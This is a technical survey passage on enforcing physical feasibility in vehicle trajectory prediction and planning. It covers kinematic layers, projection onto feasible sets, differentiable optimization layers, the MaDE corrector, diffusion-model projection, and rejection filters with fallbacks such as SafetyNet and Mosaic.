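On Argoverse 2, a unicycle layer alone raised HPTR's minADE from 0.88 to 1.10 meters, and adding boundaries lowered it to 0.95. The most probable mode ended 5.51 meters from the recorded endpoint, compared with 5.60 for HPTR, but 30% of forecasts missed that endpoint by over 2 meters, compared with 26% for HPTR. The share of infeasible trajectories fell from 89.1% to zero.

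The largest differences appear on unfamiliar roads. Left U-turns occur only in the validation data, so no network was trained on them. The best of six modes ended 20.19 meters from the recorded endpoint with HPTR, 28.00 with the unicycle layer and 3.84 with boundaries. Every forecast still missed by more than 2 meters. The unicycle layer's best mode was no better than its most probable one, which suggests none of its alternatives described a U-turn.

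Abouelazm and colleagues also took 100 scenes and bent the road ahead in three different ways, each at 18 strengths.

| Road | HPTR: trajectories leaving the road | With boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 0.17% |
| Smooth turn | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Double turn | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Ripples | 61.0% | 0.34% |
| All attacks combined | 66.0% | 1.0% |

The attacks give HPTR a map with the new road, but it still predicts motion that fits the old one. This cannot happen with the boundary network because it derives its path from the new map. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the remaining cases to the smoothing of the boundaries. Pure pursuit could add others because it follows the path only approximately and cuts corners. The attacks were not run on the version with only a unicycle layer, but nothing in that layer's equations would keep the predicted motion on the road.

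This constraint differs from a limit on acceleration because real drivers sometimes violate it. The failures that *DONUT* examined include drivers leaving the road and driving against the permitted direction, and a network confined to legal directions cannot forecast either. The constraint also depends on the map, and in 0.28% of Argoverse 2 scenes, gaps in the map data prevented the software from finding any boundaries. The method covers only vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists are less bound to the road.

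### Controls and waypoints in end-to-end driving

To plan the ego vehicle's path, some end-to-end models output control commands and others output waypoints (future positions). The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists steering angles, throttle and brake values, and waypoints among the possible outputs. According to *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (2023), the competitive methods in the CARLA driving simulator at that time predicted waypoints.

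NVIDIA's Alpamayo generates a written explanation of its driving decision before it plans, and it outputs the plan as controls. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature at intervals of 0.1 seconds, which a unicycle model converts into a 6.4-second path with forward Euler steps. NVIDIA's researchers first tried waypoints and found that sensor noise in the recorded positions often disrupted training. Controls also led to better driving in closed loop, where the model's plans affect the situations it faces next. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that version 1.5 has the same architecture. It calls the output waypoints, which is accurate only for the positions after conversion. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) also describes acceleration and curvature values that the system converts into a trajectory.

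Unlike Cui and colleagues' layer, Alpamayo is trained to reproduce the controls themselves. The researchers calculate these controls from each recorded trajectory, with a term that suppresses high-frequency noise. This avoids long chains of gradients, but the loss doesn't directly measure where the car ends up. Errors in acceleration can have the same squared error and lead to very different positions. An acceleration that is 0.1 m/s² too high throughout puts the car 2 meters too far ahead after 6.4 seconds, while an error that alternates between plus and minus 0.1 m/s² puts it only 3 centimeters off.

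*CtrlWAM* (2026), a model that predicts future video together with actions, uses the same two controls and states feasibility bounds of 9.8 m/s² and 0.33 per meter. Both bounds are more than 12 standard deviations from the average in its training data, so they would catch only gross errors. As in the forecasting models, keeping each control within its own bound does not guarantee that the motion stays within the friction limit.

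Controls suit the ego vehicle better than they suit other road users. The developer knows its wheelbase, and its own sensors measure its speed directly, which removes much of the error in the starting state. The main argument for waypoints is that many benchmarks are designed for them. *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) removes this obstacle by using a differentiable vehicle model, such as the bicycle model, to convert throttle, steering and brake commands into waypoints. A network that outputs commands can then be trained and compared with others on these benchmarks.

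## Projecting and correcting predictions after they are made

Adding a penalty or a kinematic layer requires retraining the predictor. Alternatively, a separate program can take finished trajectories from any predictor and correct the physically impossible ones. Some correction methods can also run inside the network during training, so the network learns to work with them.

A correction program usually takes only the trajectory as input, not the scene, so it cannot determine which feasible trajectory the driver is likely to choose. On recorded traffic, one such program removed most violations but raised the average position error by more than 50%.

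### The nearest feasible trajectory

Projection replaces a prediction with the nearest member of the feasible set. For a predicted trajectory $\hat y$ and a feasible set $\mathcal C$, it solves a least-squares problem with constraints:

$$\Pi_{\mathcal C}(\hat y) = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal C}\ \lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2$$

A prediction that is already feasible stays as it is.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s, and a predictor with half-second steps forecasts a speed of 4 m/s for each of the next three steps. This puts the car 2, 4 and 6 meters ahead. The first step would require braking at 12 m/s². If the limit is 8 m/s² for both braking and accelerating, the speed can change by at most 4 m/s per step.

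The simplest repair is to clamp each speed to the range reachable from the previous one. Projection considers all three steps together.

| Trajectory | Speeds (m/s) | Positions (m) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 6 | −12, 0, 0 |
| Clamped step by step | 6, 4, 4 | 3, 5, 7 | −8, −4, 0 |
| Projected by position | 6, 2, 4 | 3, 4, 6 | −8, −8, 4 |
| Projected by position and speed | 6, 2.8, 3.6 | 3, 4.4, 6.2 | −8, −6.4, 1.6 |

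Which feasible trajectory is nearest to the prediction depends on how the developer measures distance. The clamped car remains a meter ahead of the prediction. Projection by position matches the second and third points exactly, but the car must brake to 2 m/s and then speed up again, which was not in the prediction. If the developer measures distance in speeds alone, projection returns the clamped trajectory. The last row weights errors in position and in distance traveled per step equally, which makes the extra braking milder.

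Projection has a useful property if the feasible set is convex, meaning that every blend of two members is also a member. For any feasible trajectory *z*,

$$\lVert \Pi_{\mathcal C}(\hat y) - z\rVert^2 \le \lVert \hat y - z\rVert^2 - \lVert \hat y - \Pi_{\mathcal C}(\hat y)\rVert^2$$

Projection moves the forecast closer to every feasible trajectory, so it cannot increase the squared error if the car's actual path is feasible. Clamping, however, can make the forecast less accurate. If the car in the example actually reaches 3, 4 and 6 meters, clamping raises the average error from 0.33 to 0.67 meters.

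A drawback of projection is that it always moves an infeasible forecast onto the boundary of the feasible set. The corrected car brakes, accelerates or turns exactly at its limit for at least one step. If the limits are wide enough to allow emergency maneuvers, a projected forecast may show an emergency stop when the original was only a noisy prediction of ordinary braking.

### Easy and hard projections

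Projection is easiest with a double integrator, whose controls are the accelerations along two axes. The predicted positions are then linear functions of the accelerations. If each acceleration has a fixed range, projection minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints, which is a quadratic program. For a 60-step forecast, the solver chooses 120 accelerations. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum. A solution exists because constant velocity is always feasible.

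This problem can also include a friction limit on the combined acceleration. The limit confines each acceleration to a disc, which is convex, but the problem is then no longer a quadratic program.

The bicycle model makes the feasible set non-convex because position depends on the sine and cosine of the heading, so the average of two feasible trajectories can be infeasible. For example, suppose two cars drive at 10 m/s, one heading 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right. Each moves forward 0.87 meters in a 0.1-second step, so the average of their trajectories does too. But the average heading is straight ahead and the average speed is 10 m/s, which under the model would move a car forward a full meter.

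In a non-convex problem, a solver may return a trajectory that is better than similar trajectories but not the best overall. If a forecast ends directly behind the car, a left U-turn and a right U-turn can be equally close to the forecast, and the solver's starting guess determines which one it finds. Chen and Paternain (2025) point out in *PAD-TRO* that nonlinear solvers do not always find an optimal or even a feasible trajectory.

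Sometimes no feasible trajectory exists. Yu and colleagues, for example, limit speed to 22 m/s and braking to 8 m/s². A car tracked at 25 m/s can slow only to 23.4 m/s within their 0.2-second step, so every possible next state breaks the speed limit. A correction program needs a rule for this case, such as allowing the excess speed while the car brakes.

### Solvers as network layers

If the correction runs during training, backpropagation needs to know how the corrected trajectory changes when the prediction changes. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, solved this for quadratic programs. Their layer computes

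$$z^\star = \arg\min_z\ \tfrac12 z^{\mathsf T} Q z + q^{\mathsf T} z \quad\text{subject to}\quad Az = b,\quad Gz \le h$$

To project a prediction with a quadratic program, a developer sets *Q* to the identity matrix and *q* to minus the prediction. The equations *Az* = *b* encode the motion model, and the inequalities encode the limits.

At the solution, the pull toward the prediction balances the push from the limits that the trajectory touches. This balance is one of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker optimality conditions. Amos and Kolter differentiate these conditions to get a system of linear equations for the gradient. The solver has already done most of the computation needed to solve that system, so finding the gradient takes almost no extra time.

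Finding the solution itself takes a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, so doubling the horizon takes about eight times as long. In 2017, the practical maximum was about 1,000 variables, and far fewer for real-time use. A graphics processor solved a batch of 128 problems, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities, in 0.18 seconds, or 1.4 milliseconds per problem. A standard commercial solver on an ordinary processor took 4.7 seconds for the same batch.

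Each motion equation in a trajectory problem links only neighboring time steps, so most entries of the matrices are zero, and solvers can use this sparsity to run faster. *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (2021) describes a solver for such sparse problems that is on average ten times as fast as OptNet's.

A differentiable layer can still block the training signal. In the braking example, moving the first predicted position from 2 to 2.1 meters does not change the projected trajectory. The loss therefore provides no gradient for correcting that point, just as it provides none for a clipped control in a kinematic layer.

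### Newer constraint layers

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Pinet*, replace the general solver with one specialized for projection onto convex sets. It introduces auxiliary variables for the limited quantities and splits the problem into two easier ones. For a vehicle modeled as an integrator, each iteration would do the following:

1. Move the candidate to the nearest point that satisfies the motion equations.
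2. Clip the accelerations to their limits and pull the positions toward the original prediction.
3. Combine the two results into the starting point for the next iteration.

With enough iterations, the result comes as close to the true projection as desired. In practice, the layer stops after a fixed number of iterations and returns a point from the first step. This point satisfies the motion equations exactly, but the trajectory may still exceed the limits slightly. Grontas and colleagues use the layer to plan the motion of several vehicles. They discourage penalties, partly because penalties can change the solution considerably even when a developer tunes the weights carefully.

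Other layers, such as RAYEN, which Grontas and colleagues describe, avoid iteration. RAYEN draws a line from a fixed point inside the feasible set to the prediction and stops at the boundary. This is fast, but the result isn't the nearest feasible trajectory. In the braking example, if the fixed point is the trajectory that continues at 10 m/s, the line meets the boundary at positions of 3, 6 and 9 meters. The car brakes to 6 m/s and stays at that speed, because shortening the line to make the first step feasible also changes the other two.

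RAYEN also assumes that the feasible set is the same for every input. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026), which proposes another layer that needs no iterative solver, distinguishes such fixed sets from those that depend on the input. Motion prediction usually needs input-dependent sets because the positions a car can reach depend on its current speed, even if its acceleration limit is constant.

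HardNet uses a closed formula to handle constraint sets that depend on the input. According to *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), the formula requires linearly independent constraints, so there can be no more constraints than outputs. For motion along one axis, a braking limit at every step already uses one constraint per predicted position, so adding a speed limit at every step would make too many.

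*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to nonlinear constraints, which would include the bicycle model. Its layer approximates the constraints by linear ones near the current output, takes a cautious step toward satisfying them, and repeats. Under certain regularity conditions, this provably reaches any desired tolerance. A developer would have to check whether those conditions hold for the motion model, especially near standstill, where steering has almost no effect.

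### Completion and correction

In *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021), the network outputs only some of the variables, and a completion step calculates the rest from the equality constraints. In a motion model, the controls determine all later states, so completion amounts to a kinematic layer.

A correction step then deals with the inequalities, such as limits on speed. It changes the controls *z* in the direction that reduces the squared excess and completes the trajectory again:

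$$z \leftarrow z - \gamma\,\nabla_z \lVert \max(0,\ g(z))\rVert^2$$

Here *g* is positive where the trajectory exceeds a limit, and γ is the step size. Suppose the limit on acceleration is 8 m/s² and the network outputs 10. With γ at 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the excess, which leaves 9.6 after one step and 8.2 after ten. The value approaches 8 but never reaches it.

Donti and colleagues prove convergence only for linear constraints. For other constraints, they expect the correction to work if it starts close to a feasible point, so they train the network with a penalty that brings its predictions close to one. They use few correction steps in training and can use more when the network is in use. Grontas and colleagues consider this procedure similar to a soft constraint applied when the network is in use.

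### Clamping and smoothing recorded traffic

Several methods correct predictions without changing the predictor. Yu and colleagues compared three of them on forecasts from the same predictors: clamping, Kalman smoothing and their own Markovian Dynamics Enforcer (MaDE).

Their version of clamping is weaker than the one in the braking example. It moves each predicted heading and speed into its permitted range without considering the previous step, so it cannot prevent a speed from jumping between two permitted values. It also leaves all positions unchanged.

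The Kalman smoother runs forward and backward, like the one Yao used to clean recordings, but here it treats the forecast as the noisy measurements. In the forward pass, a motion model predicts the next state from the previous one, and the filter averages this prediction with the forecast, giving more weight to the less uncertain of the two. If the motion model predicts 10 m/s, the forecast is 4 m/s and both are equally uncertain, the result is 7 m/s.

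Smoothing uses the entire forecast but does not enforce a limit. In the forward pass just described, a forecast of 0 m/s would give a speed of 5 m/s. Slowing to that from 10 m/s in half a second requires braking at 10 m/s², which exceeds the limit of 8 m/s².

### How the Markovian Dynamics Enforcer works

MaDE adapts completion and correction to forecasts whose controls are unknown. It processes a trajectory one step at a time:

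1. From the previous state and the predicted next one, it infers the acceleration and steering angle that would connect them.
2. It advances the bicycle model by one step with these controls and replaces the predicted state with the result.
3. If the new state or its controls exceed a limit, it adjusts the controls by gradient descent, clips them to their permitted ranges and recomputes the state.
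4. The final state becomes the starting point for the next step.

The third step repeats until no limit is exceeded by more than one millionth, or until it has run 50 times. The inferred controls start from simple formulas:

$$a = \frac{v_t - v_{t-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad \gamma = \arctan\left(\frac{L\,(\psi_t - \psi_{t-1})}{\bar v\,\Delta t}\right)$$

*L* is the distance between the axles, γ is now the steering angle and $\bar v$ is the average of the two speeds. One neural network adds a correction to these controls, and another adds one to the bicycle model. The formula sets the steering angle to zero below 0.5 m/s to avoid false curvature when cars are nearly stationary.

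Yu and colleagues train both networks on recorded trajectories without knowing the drivers' real controls. In one training task, MaDE infers the controls between two recorded states and has to reproduce the second state. In another, it advances the model with randomly chosen controls and has to recover those controls. Penalties keep the learned corrections small so that they don't replace the physics.

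The formulas do not use the predicted position. Suppose a forecast jumps a meter to the side while its heading and speed stay constant. The formulas give zero steering, so the corrected trajectory continues straight. If the predicted position was more accurate than the heading, this correction discards the better information. The networks can take the jump into account, but the penalties favor small changes to the forecast.

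The learned parts did not always help in simulation. On a simulated car with slipping tires, Yu and colleagues also tested a version with only the formulas, the standard bicycle model and the corrector. It broke the limits less than the full version and followed the car's true dynamics more closely, with a residual of 0.303 compared with 0.374, but the full version stayed closer to the original trajectory.

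### Results on German intersections

Yu and colleagues tested MaDE on real traffic using the inD drone recordings. They trained three kinds of network (recurrent, state-space and transformer) five times each, which gave 15 predictors, none with a motion model or a penalty. Each predictor received 2 seconds of history and forecast the next 3 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds. Each of three copies of MaDE, trained from different random starting points, then corrected the output of every predictor. They tested each of the resulting 45 pairings on 6,681 forecasts of moving vehicles.

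The table averages results over the three kinds of network. The residual measures the distance to a bicycle model with axles 2.7 meters apart. The smoother is the version tuned for a low residual.

| Trajectories | Final error (m) | Dynamics residual | Steps that break a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | | 0.040 | 0.47% |
| Uncorrected forecasts | 1.72 | 0.171 | 5.04% |
| Clamping | 1.72 | 0.168 | 4.1% |
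| Kalman smoother | 1.82 | 0.028 | 7.8% |
| MaDE without the corrector | | | 11.78% |
| MaDE | 3.02 | 0.007 | 0.96% |

MaDE reduced the residual by 96% and the violation rate by 81%, but it increased the average displacement error from about 0.65 to 1.14 meters. Across the three kinds of network, the average error rose by a factor of 1.57 to 1.83 and the final error by a factor of 1.66 to 1.85.

Clamping had little effect because most violations concern the steering angle, which it doesn't control. The smoother raised the final error by only 6%, but its output broke the limits more often than the original forecasts did. Evidently, a trajectory can follow the motion model and still break the limits. MaDE without its corrector replaces every state with one that its model can produce, yet it more than doubled the violation rate and did worse than the uncorrected forecasts in all 45 pairings.

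The corrector clips the controls, so it almost eliminated violations of the control limits. Nearly all remaining violations concern heading or speed. MaDE violated these state limits more often than the uncorrected recurrent and state-space predictors did, but less often than the transformers.

The results also depend on which vehicles the test includes. Adding stationary vehicles increases the test set to 54,465 forecasts, on which MaDE reduces the violation rate from 13.8% to 7.8%. For moving vehicles alone, the rate after correction is 0.96%.

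Even the random starting point of MaDE's training considerably affected how often its predictions broke a limit. Copies trained from different starting points did so in 0.4% to 1.6% of steps. The copy with the most violations had the lowest residual and the lowest position error, so which copy is best depends on which measure matters most.

### Runtime and unfinished corrections

Correcting one trajectory with MaDE took 4.9 milliseconds on average on a desktop graphics card, and 2.5 milliseconds per trajectory in batches of 16. The smoother took 3.9 milliseconds for one trajectory and 0.27 milliseconds per trajectory in a batch. Clamping added almost nothing to the half millisecond the predictor took.

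MaDE's running time varies widely around its averages. For the single forecast that Yu and colleagues timed, 38 of the 45 pairings took less than 3 milliseconds, while the other seven took 9 to 35. In those seven, the corrector used all 50 iterations on at least one step. Such cases also slow down batches, because every trajectory has to wait for the slowest one. Yu and colleagues do not claim that MaDE is ready for real-time use in a vehicle.

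Correction was usually unnecessary across the full test, and the median number of iterations was zero. In 0.964% of the 4.5 million steps, the corrector used all its iterations and a limit was still broken. Each forecast has 15 steps, so these failures affect between 1% and 14.5% of trajectories, depending on how closely they cluster.

Infeasible states are likely to cluster, because each step starts from the previous corrected state. If that state is still infeasible, there may be no permitted control that can bring the vehicle back within the limits in a single step, as with the earlier car at 25 m/s. MaDE cannot return to a previous step and brake sooner.

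### Closer to the model than real cars are

The corrected forecasts have a lower residual than the recordings, at 0.007 compared with 0.040. This is an improvement if the recordings deviate from the model because of measurement noise, which a correction should remove. But if real cars move differently from the model, the correction removes genuine motion.

Both causes are present in inD. The recordings contain tracking errors, and not every vehicle has its axles 2.7 meters apart. The model also describes the motion of the rear axle, whereas recordings usually describe the center of the car. At 5 m/s on a radius of 6 meters, the center moves sideways about 0.22 meters per step, and this appears as an error in the residual even though the car is driving normally.

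The position errors suggest that MaDE removes more than noise. Replacing each prediction with the nearest trajectory in a convex set would not have increased the squared error if the set contained the real trajectories. MaDE can increase it because the set of trajectories the bicycle model allows is non-convex, the recorded trajectories lie outside that set, and step-by-step correction doesn't find the nearest trajectory.

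The smoother uses the same 2.7-meter bicycle model as MaDE, and its output also fits that model more closely than the recordings do, but it loses hardly any accuracy. The bicycle model alone therefore doesn't explain MaDE's loss of accuracy. The step-by-step procedure is a more likely cause, since each corrected state carries over errors from the one before. Projecting the whole forecast with the limits included would test this explanation, but the study did not include that comparison.

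Yu and colleagues see no evidence that the corrected trajectories are more physically accurate than the recordings. A low residual is still useful if the trajectories feed a program that requires them to fit a bicycle model, as some simulators do. For a planner that relies on another car's predicted position 3 seconds ahead, an extra 1.3 meters of error is a serious drawback. A developer could check a corrector before using it by applying it to recorded trajectories and measuring how far it moves them. Shifts much larger than the measurement noise would show that it alters real motion.

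### Correcting a plan with another network

*A Differentiable Constraint-Aware Motion Planning Module for Unsupervised Trajectory Optimization* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a second network to correct plans for the ego vehicle. The network takes the waypoints from an end-to-end driving model, along with the map and the surrounding traffic, and outputs accelerations and steering angles, which a bicycle model converts into a new path. The training loss penalizes distance from the original waypoints, collisions, leaving the lane and speeding.

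On 6,019 nuScenes test samples, collisions fell from 49 to 11 and lane departures from 17 to 3. The network can steer a predicted path around another car because it uses scene information that a projection onto vehicle limits doesn't have.

The paper's constraints are soft, although it describes them as hard. They act only through the training loss, with Lagrange multipliers as adjustable weights, and the remaining collisions and lane departures show that they can be violated. In the printed algorithm these weights can only grow, because the penalty stays slightly above zero even when the plan satisfies the constraint. The listed constraints also don't limit acceleration or steering, so a path that obeys the bicycle equations may still require impossible controls.

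### Projection inside diffusion models

Diffusion models also allow correction during generation, because a program can project the unfinished trajectory between denoising steps. The network can then adapt the rest of the trajectory to the correction.

*Dynamics-aware Diffusion Models for Planning and Control* (2025) projects trajectories onto the feasible set for systems with known linear dynamics, where projection requires only a matrix multiplication. According to the paper, a single projection at the end can move the trajectory a long way, so its method blends in a projection after each denoising step to bring the trajectory gradually toward the feasible set.

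Predictions are harder to correct when the dynamics are nonlinear. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu et al., 2025) corrects them one time step at a time. From the current state, it simulates the most extreme combinations of controls, which for a car would be full braking or full acceleration with the wheels turned fully left or right. It treats every blend of the resulting states as reachable, picks the one closest to the prediction, and continues from there. Some blends may be impossible in reality, so the result is only approximately feasible.

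This procedure shares the main weakness of clamping. It chooses the closest state at each step without considering how that choice affects later steps. In one test with a simulated one-legged robot, the corrected trajectory drifted far from the prediction even though a feasible trajectory existed close to it. Bouvier and colleagues reduced the drift by also pulling each state toward a reference trajectory.

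Chen and Paternain sample candidates for the next state instead of solving an optimization problem at each step. For a simulated quadrotor flying between obstacles, their planner eliminated the dynamics error and succeeded about four times as often as an earlier method that used a soft penalty.

The timing of the projections matters a great deal. At the start of denoising, the trajectory is almost pure noise, and the feasible trajectory nearest to it has nothing to do with the task. Projecting at that point can commit the model to a poor plan. Bouvier and colleagues compared three schedules:

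| Timing of projection | Survival score, one-legged robot | Quadcopters that passed a slalom course |
|---|---|---|
| After every denoising step | 27% | 0% |
| Gradually, once the noise is low | 65% | 81% |
| Only at the end | 63% | 79% |

All three schedules made the trajectories about equally feasible, but early projection ruined their quality. Projecting gradually was no better than projecting once at the end, so repeated correction may be unnecessary when the model's output is already nearly feasible. *ChronoForest* (2026) uses a planner that nudges trajectories toward a goal instead of projecting them, but it also caps its corrections while the noise is high because no stable plan exists yet.

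Bouvier and colleagues found no significant difference in feasibility or quality between networks trained with projections and networks that applied them only after training. Their simulator was not differentiable, so the training signal was incomplete. The result might differ for a bicycle model with exact gradients.

These experiments involved legged robots and drones, not cars. On a real four-legged robot, a network that predicts both states and controls, and uses the controls to keep the motion feasible, succeeded in 23 of 30 walks. An ordinary diffusion model succeeded in 10 of 30. Among the driving planners discussed earlier, *FeaXDrive* is closest to these methods, but it steers its trajectories toward the road during denoising and doesn't project them onto a feasible set.

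A diffusion model can also generate controls directly, so that every trajectory follows the motion model and needs no projection. In Bouvier and colleagues' tests, this worked very well on some robots and poorly on others. Predicting states and controls together gave more consistent results in most of their simulations.

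## Rejecting infeasible predictions and falling back

A rejection filter discards infeasible predictions and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas correcting an infeasible trajectory produces one that the predictor never proposed. If too little remains after filtering, the system switches to a fallback. The filter needs no training and works with any predictor.

Every trajectory that passes the filter meets the limits tested, but a discarded mode may have been the only one that predicted what the driver does next. If the filter rejects predictions often, the system's quality depends mainly on the fallback.

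### The algorithm

For a predictor that outputs several modes with probabilities, the filter works as follows:

1. For each mode, compute the acceleration, the curvature and any other quantity that has a limit.
2. Discard every mode that exceeds a limit at any step.
3. Divide the probabilities of the remaining modes by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. If no mode remains, draw new trajectories from the predictor or use the fallback.

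Sampling again after a rejection only helps if the predictor's output is random. A diffusion model generates a new trajectory each time, but a network that outputs six fixed modes returns the same six for the same input, so the system has to go straight to the fallback.

Let *P*(*S*) be the probability that one draw falls in some group *S* of feasible trajectories, and *A* the probability that a draw is feasible at all. The filter returns a member of *S* if the first draw falls in *S*, or if the first draw is infeasible and the second falls in *S*, and so on:

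$$P(S) + (1-A)\,P(S) + (1-A)^2\,P(S) + \dots = \frac{P(S)}{A}$$

This is the probability of *S* given that the trajectory is feasible. A feasible trajectory that was twice as likely as another therefore stays twice as likely. Renormalizing a list of modes has the same effect without any new draws.

### How many draws it takes

Getting one feasible trajectory takes 1/*A* draws on average. About 65% of the trajectories from GoalNet, the unconstrained network described earlier, broke the curvature limit. A predictor that samples trajectories at random and has that failure rate would need an average of 2.9 draws. The other two rates in the table are for two versions of HPTR on Argoverse 2.

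| Trajectories that fail | Average draws per feasible trajectory | Chance that ten draws all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2.9 | 1.3% |
| 89% | 9.1 | 31% |
| 99.6% | 250 | 96% |

These figures assume the failure rate is the same in every scene. If a predictor's draws are feasible 65% of the time in half of all scenes and 5% of the time in the other half, the overall rate is still 35%, but the average number of draws rises from 2.9 to 10.8. In a scene where the predictor never produces a feasible trajectory, the loop would never end. Software in a moving car therefore needs a cap on the number of draws and a fallback for when it reaches the cap.

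### When the discarded mode was the right one

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to cross a junction while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The predictor outputs three modes for that car, and the curvature limit is 0.3 per meter.

| Mode | Probability | Highest curvature (per meter) | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at constant speed | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 |
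| Straight on, slowing down | 0.20 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Sharp turn across the ego vehicle's path | 0.30 | 0.32 | Discarded |

The predicted turn has a radius of 3.1 meters, but the limit requires at least 3.3. The filter discards the mode over this 20-centimeter difference, which reduces the predicted probability that the car will cut across from 30% to zero. If the car does cut across, a score that takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome would rise from 1.2 to infinity.

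A predicted turn that fails the feasibility check is probably a slightly inaccurate forecast of a real turn, so discarding it and renormalizing the remaining probabilities loses information about what the driver will do. Sharp turns and hard braking are closest to the physical limits, so small prediction errors make them infeasible more easily than they do gentle maneuvers. The filter therefore tends to remove the maneuvers that matter most for planning.

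Repairing the turn by projection would widen it to 3.3 meters and keep its probability at 0.30. Another option is to skip renormalization and leave the 0.30 unassigned, so the planner can allow for motion that the remaining modes do not cover.

### When every mode fails

The failure rate per mode does not determine how often the filter rejects every mode and returns nothing, so a developer has to count those cases directly. If each of six modes failed 65% of the time, all six would fail in 7.5% of forecasts if the failures were independent, and in 65% if the modes always passed or failed together. The failures may not be independent, because the modes come from the same network and start from the same tracked position, heading and speed. If the tracked heading is wrong, every mode may need an impossibly sharp correction in its first few steps.

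If every prediction for a car is rejected, the system needs a defined fallback, because a planner that receives no forecast might treat the road as clear. When the controller for a four-legged robot in *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) rejects a new prediction, it keeps the previous one while it remains valid, rather than assuming there is no obstacle. After that, it carries out an emergency response, which the paper does not present as a guarantee of safety.

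A simple forecast can also replace a rejected prediction. *ReForesight* (2026) falls back on a constant-velocity Kalman filter. The learned forecaster's final error over 3 seconds is only 9% lower than the filter's on average, so switching loses little accuracy in that setting.

Some planners fall back on the candidates they have rejected. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) uses a learned gate to remove every candidate whose estimated probability of leaving the drivable area exceeds 20%. If none remain, it restores the original ranking, so the gate has no effect. *AXE* (2026) lowers the scores of failing candidates so that they rank below all the others, then keeps the best 256 of 8,192, so failing candidates can advance whenever fewer than 256 pass. Both planners always have a trajectory to drive, but neither guarantees that it is feasible.

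*CoCoNav* (2026), which steers a robot through crowds, applies the same safety test to its plan, then to a library of fallback actions, and finally to emergency braking. Other systems exempt the emergency stop from testing so that some action is always available.

### SafetyNet

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, describe a filter with a fallback that they tested on public roads. It checks plans for the ego vehicle, not forecasts of other road users. A network trained on 300 hours of human driving proposes a plan, and a rule-based layer tests it in three respects:

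- Physical feasibility covers acceleration, sideways acceleration, jerk, curvature, the rate at which curvature changes, and steering jerk (that rate multiplied by speed). The bounds come from tests with the real vehicle, and some are tighter for comfort.
- Legality covers stop signs, red lights, right of way and staying on the drivable surface.
- Collision risk covers overlap with the forecast positions of other road users, as well as following distance and time to collision.

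If the plan fails any test, the layer generates alternatives along the lane that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It applies the same tests to these and executes the one closest to the rejected plan, which preserves some of the network's planned behavior. Vitelli and colleagues do not say what the layer does if every alternative fails too.

The network's kinematic layer clips jerk, acceleration and curvature, but excessive steering jerk was still among the main reasons the filter rejected its plans. The layer's listed limits do not include how quickly curvature may change, so the filter catches a fault that the layer allows.

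The simulation used 80 hours of recorded city driving. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Learned planner alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions, including any approach to within 5 centimeters of an obstacle or road boundary, fell by 95%. Passive driving, which means being well behind the human driver and more than 5 m/s slower, increased by 29.5%, which Vitelli and colleagues consider a necessary trade-off.

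The system drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers supervising. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the collision rate from simulation, 150 miles would produce 0.7 collisions, so the test was too short to confirm that rate.

The system can still fail when each plan passes its checks. In one simulated case, a permitted plan had brought the car close to the center line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. Vitelli and colleagues attribute such cases to missing limits on how close the car may come to lane boundaries and to the filter's reliance on uncertain forecasts of other vehicles.

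### Is the fallback less accurate?

Baden and colleagues object that SafetyNet's fallback reduces accuracy because rule-based predictions are less precise than learned ones. Abouelazm and colleagues add that such rules require expert knowledge. Neither group tested SafetyNet. Both discuss it as a forecasting method, but SafetyNet plans the motion of its own vehicle. A plan does not have to match what a human driver would have done, as long as it is safe and makes progress.

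Rule-based planners can be very good at that. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on the nuPlan simulation benchmark, with other vehicles reacting to the ego vehicle. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 92.12, while FlowDrive, a purely learned planner, scored 85.37. Yet PDM-Closed does very poorly on tests of how closely it matches the recorded human path. The criticism therefore applies to a rule-based fallback for forecasts, but not necessarily to one for plans.

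*Mosaic* takes one plan from PDM-Closed and one from a version of FlowDrive with added post-processing, rejects any that would cause an at-fault collision within 2 seconds, and follows the better of those that remain. It scored 94.18, higher than either planner alone, and the collision check reduced at-fault collisions from 25 for each planner to 16. Part of that reduction may come from stronger emergency braking, which Le Large and colleagues raised from about 4 to 8 m/s².

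If both plans fail, the car brakes in a straight line, and this emergency stop does not have to pass the collision check. From 10 m/s, the car stops in about 6 meters. On a bend with a radius of 20 meters, this would put it about 1 meter off its intended path.

### How often a fallback can act

If the fallback supplies a share *q* of all forecasts, and its average error is *r* times that of the learned predictor, its share of the total error is

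$$\frac{qr}{1-q+qr}$$

The fallback's share of the error reaches one half when *q* is 1/(1 + *r*). At higher *q*, most of the error comes from the fallback, so improving the fallback has more effect than improving the learned predictor.

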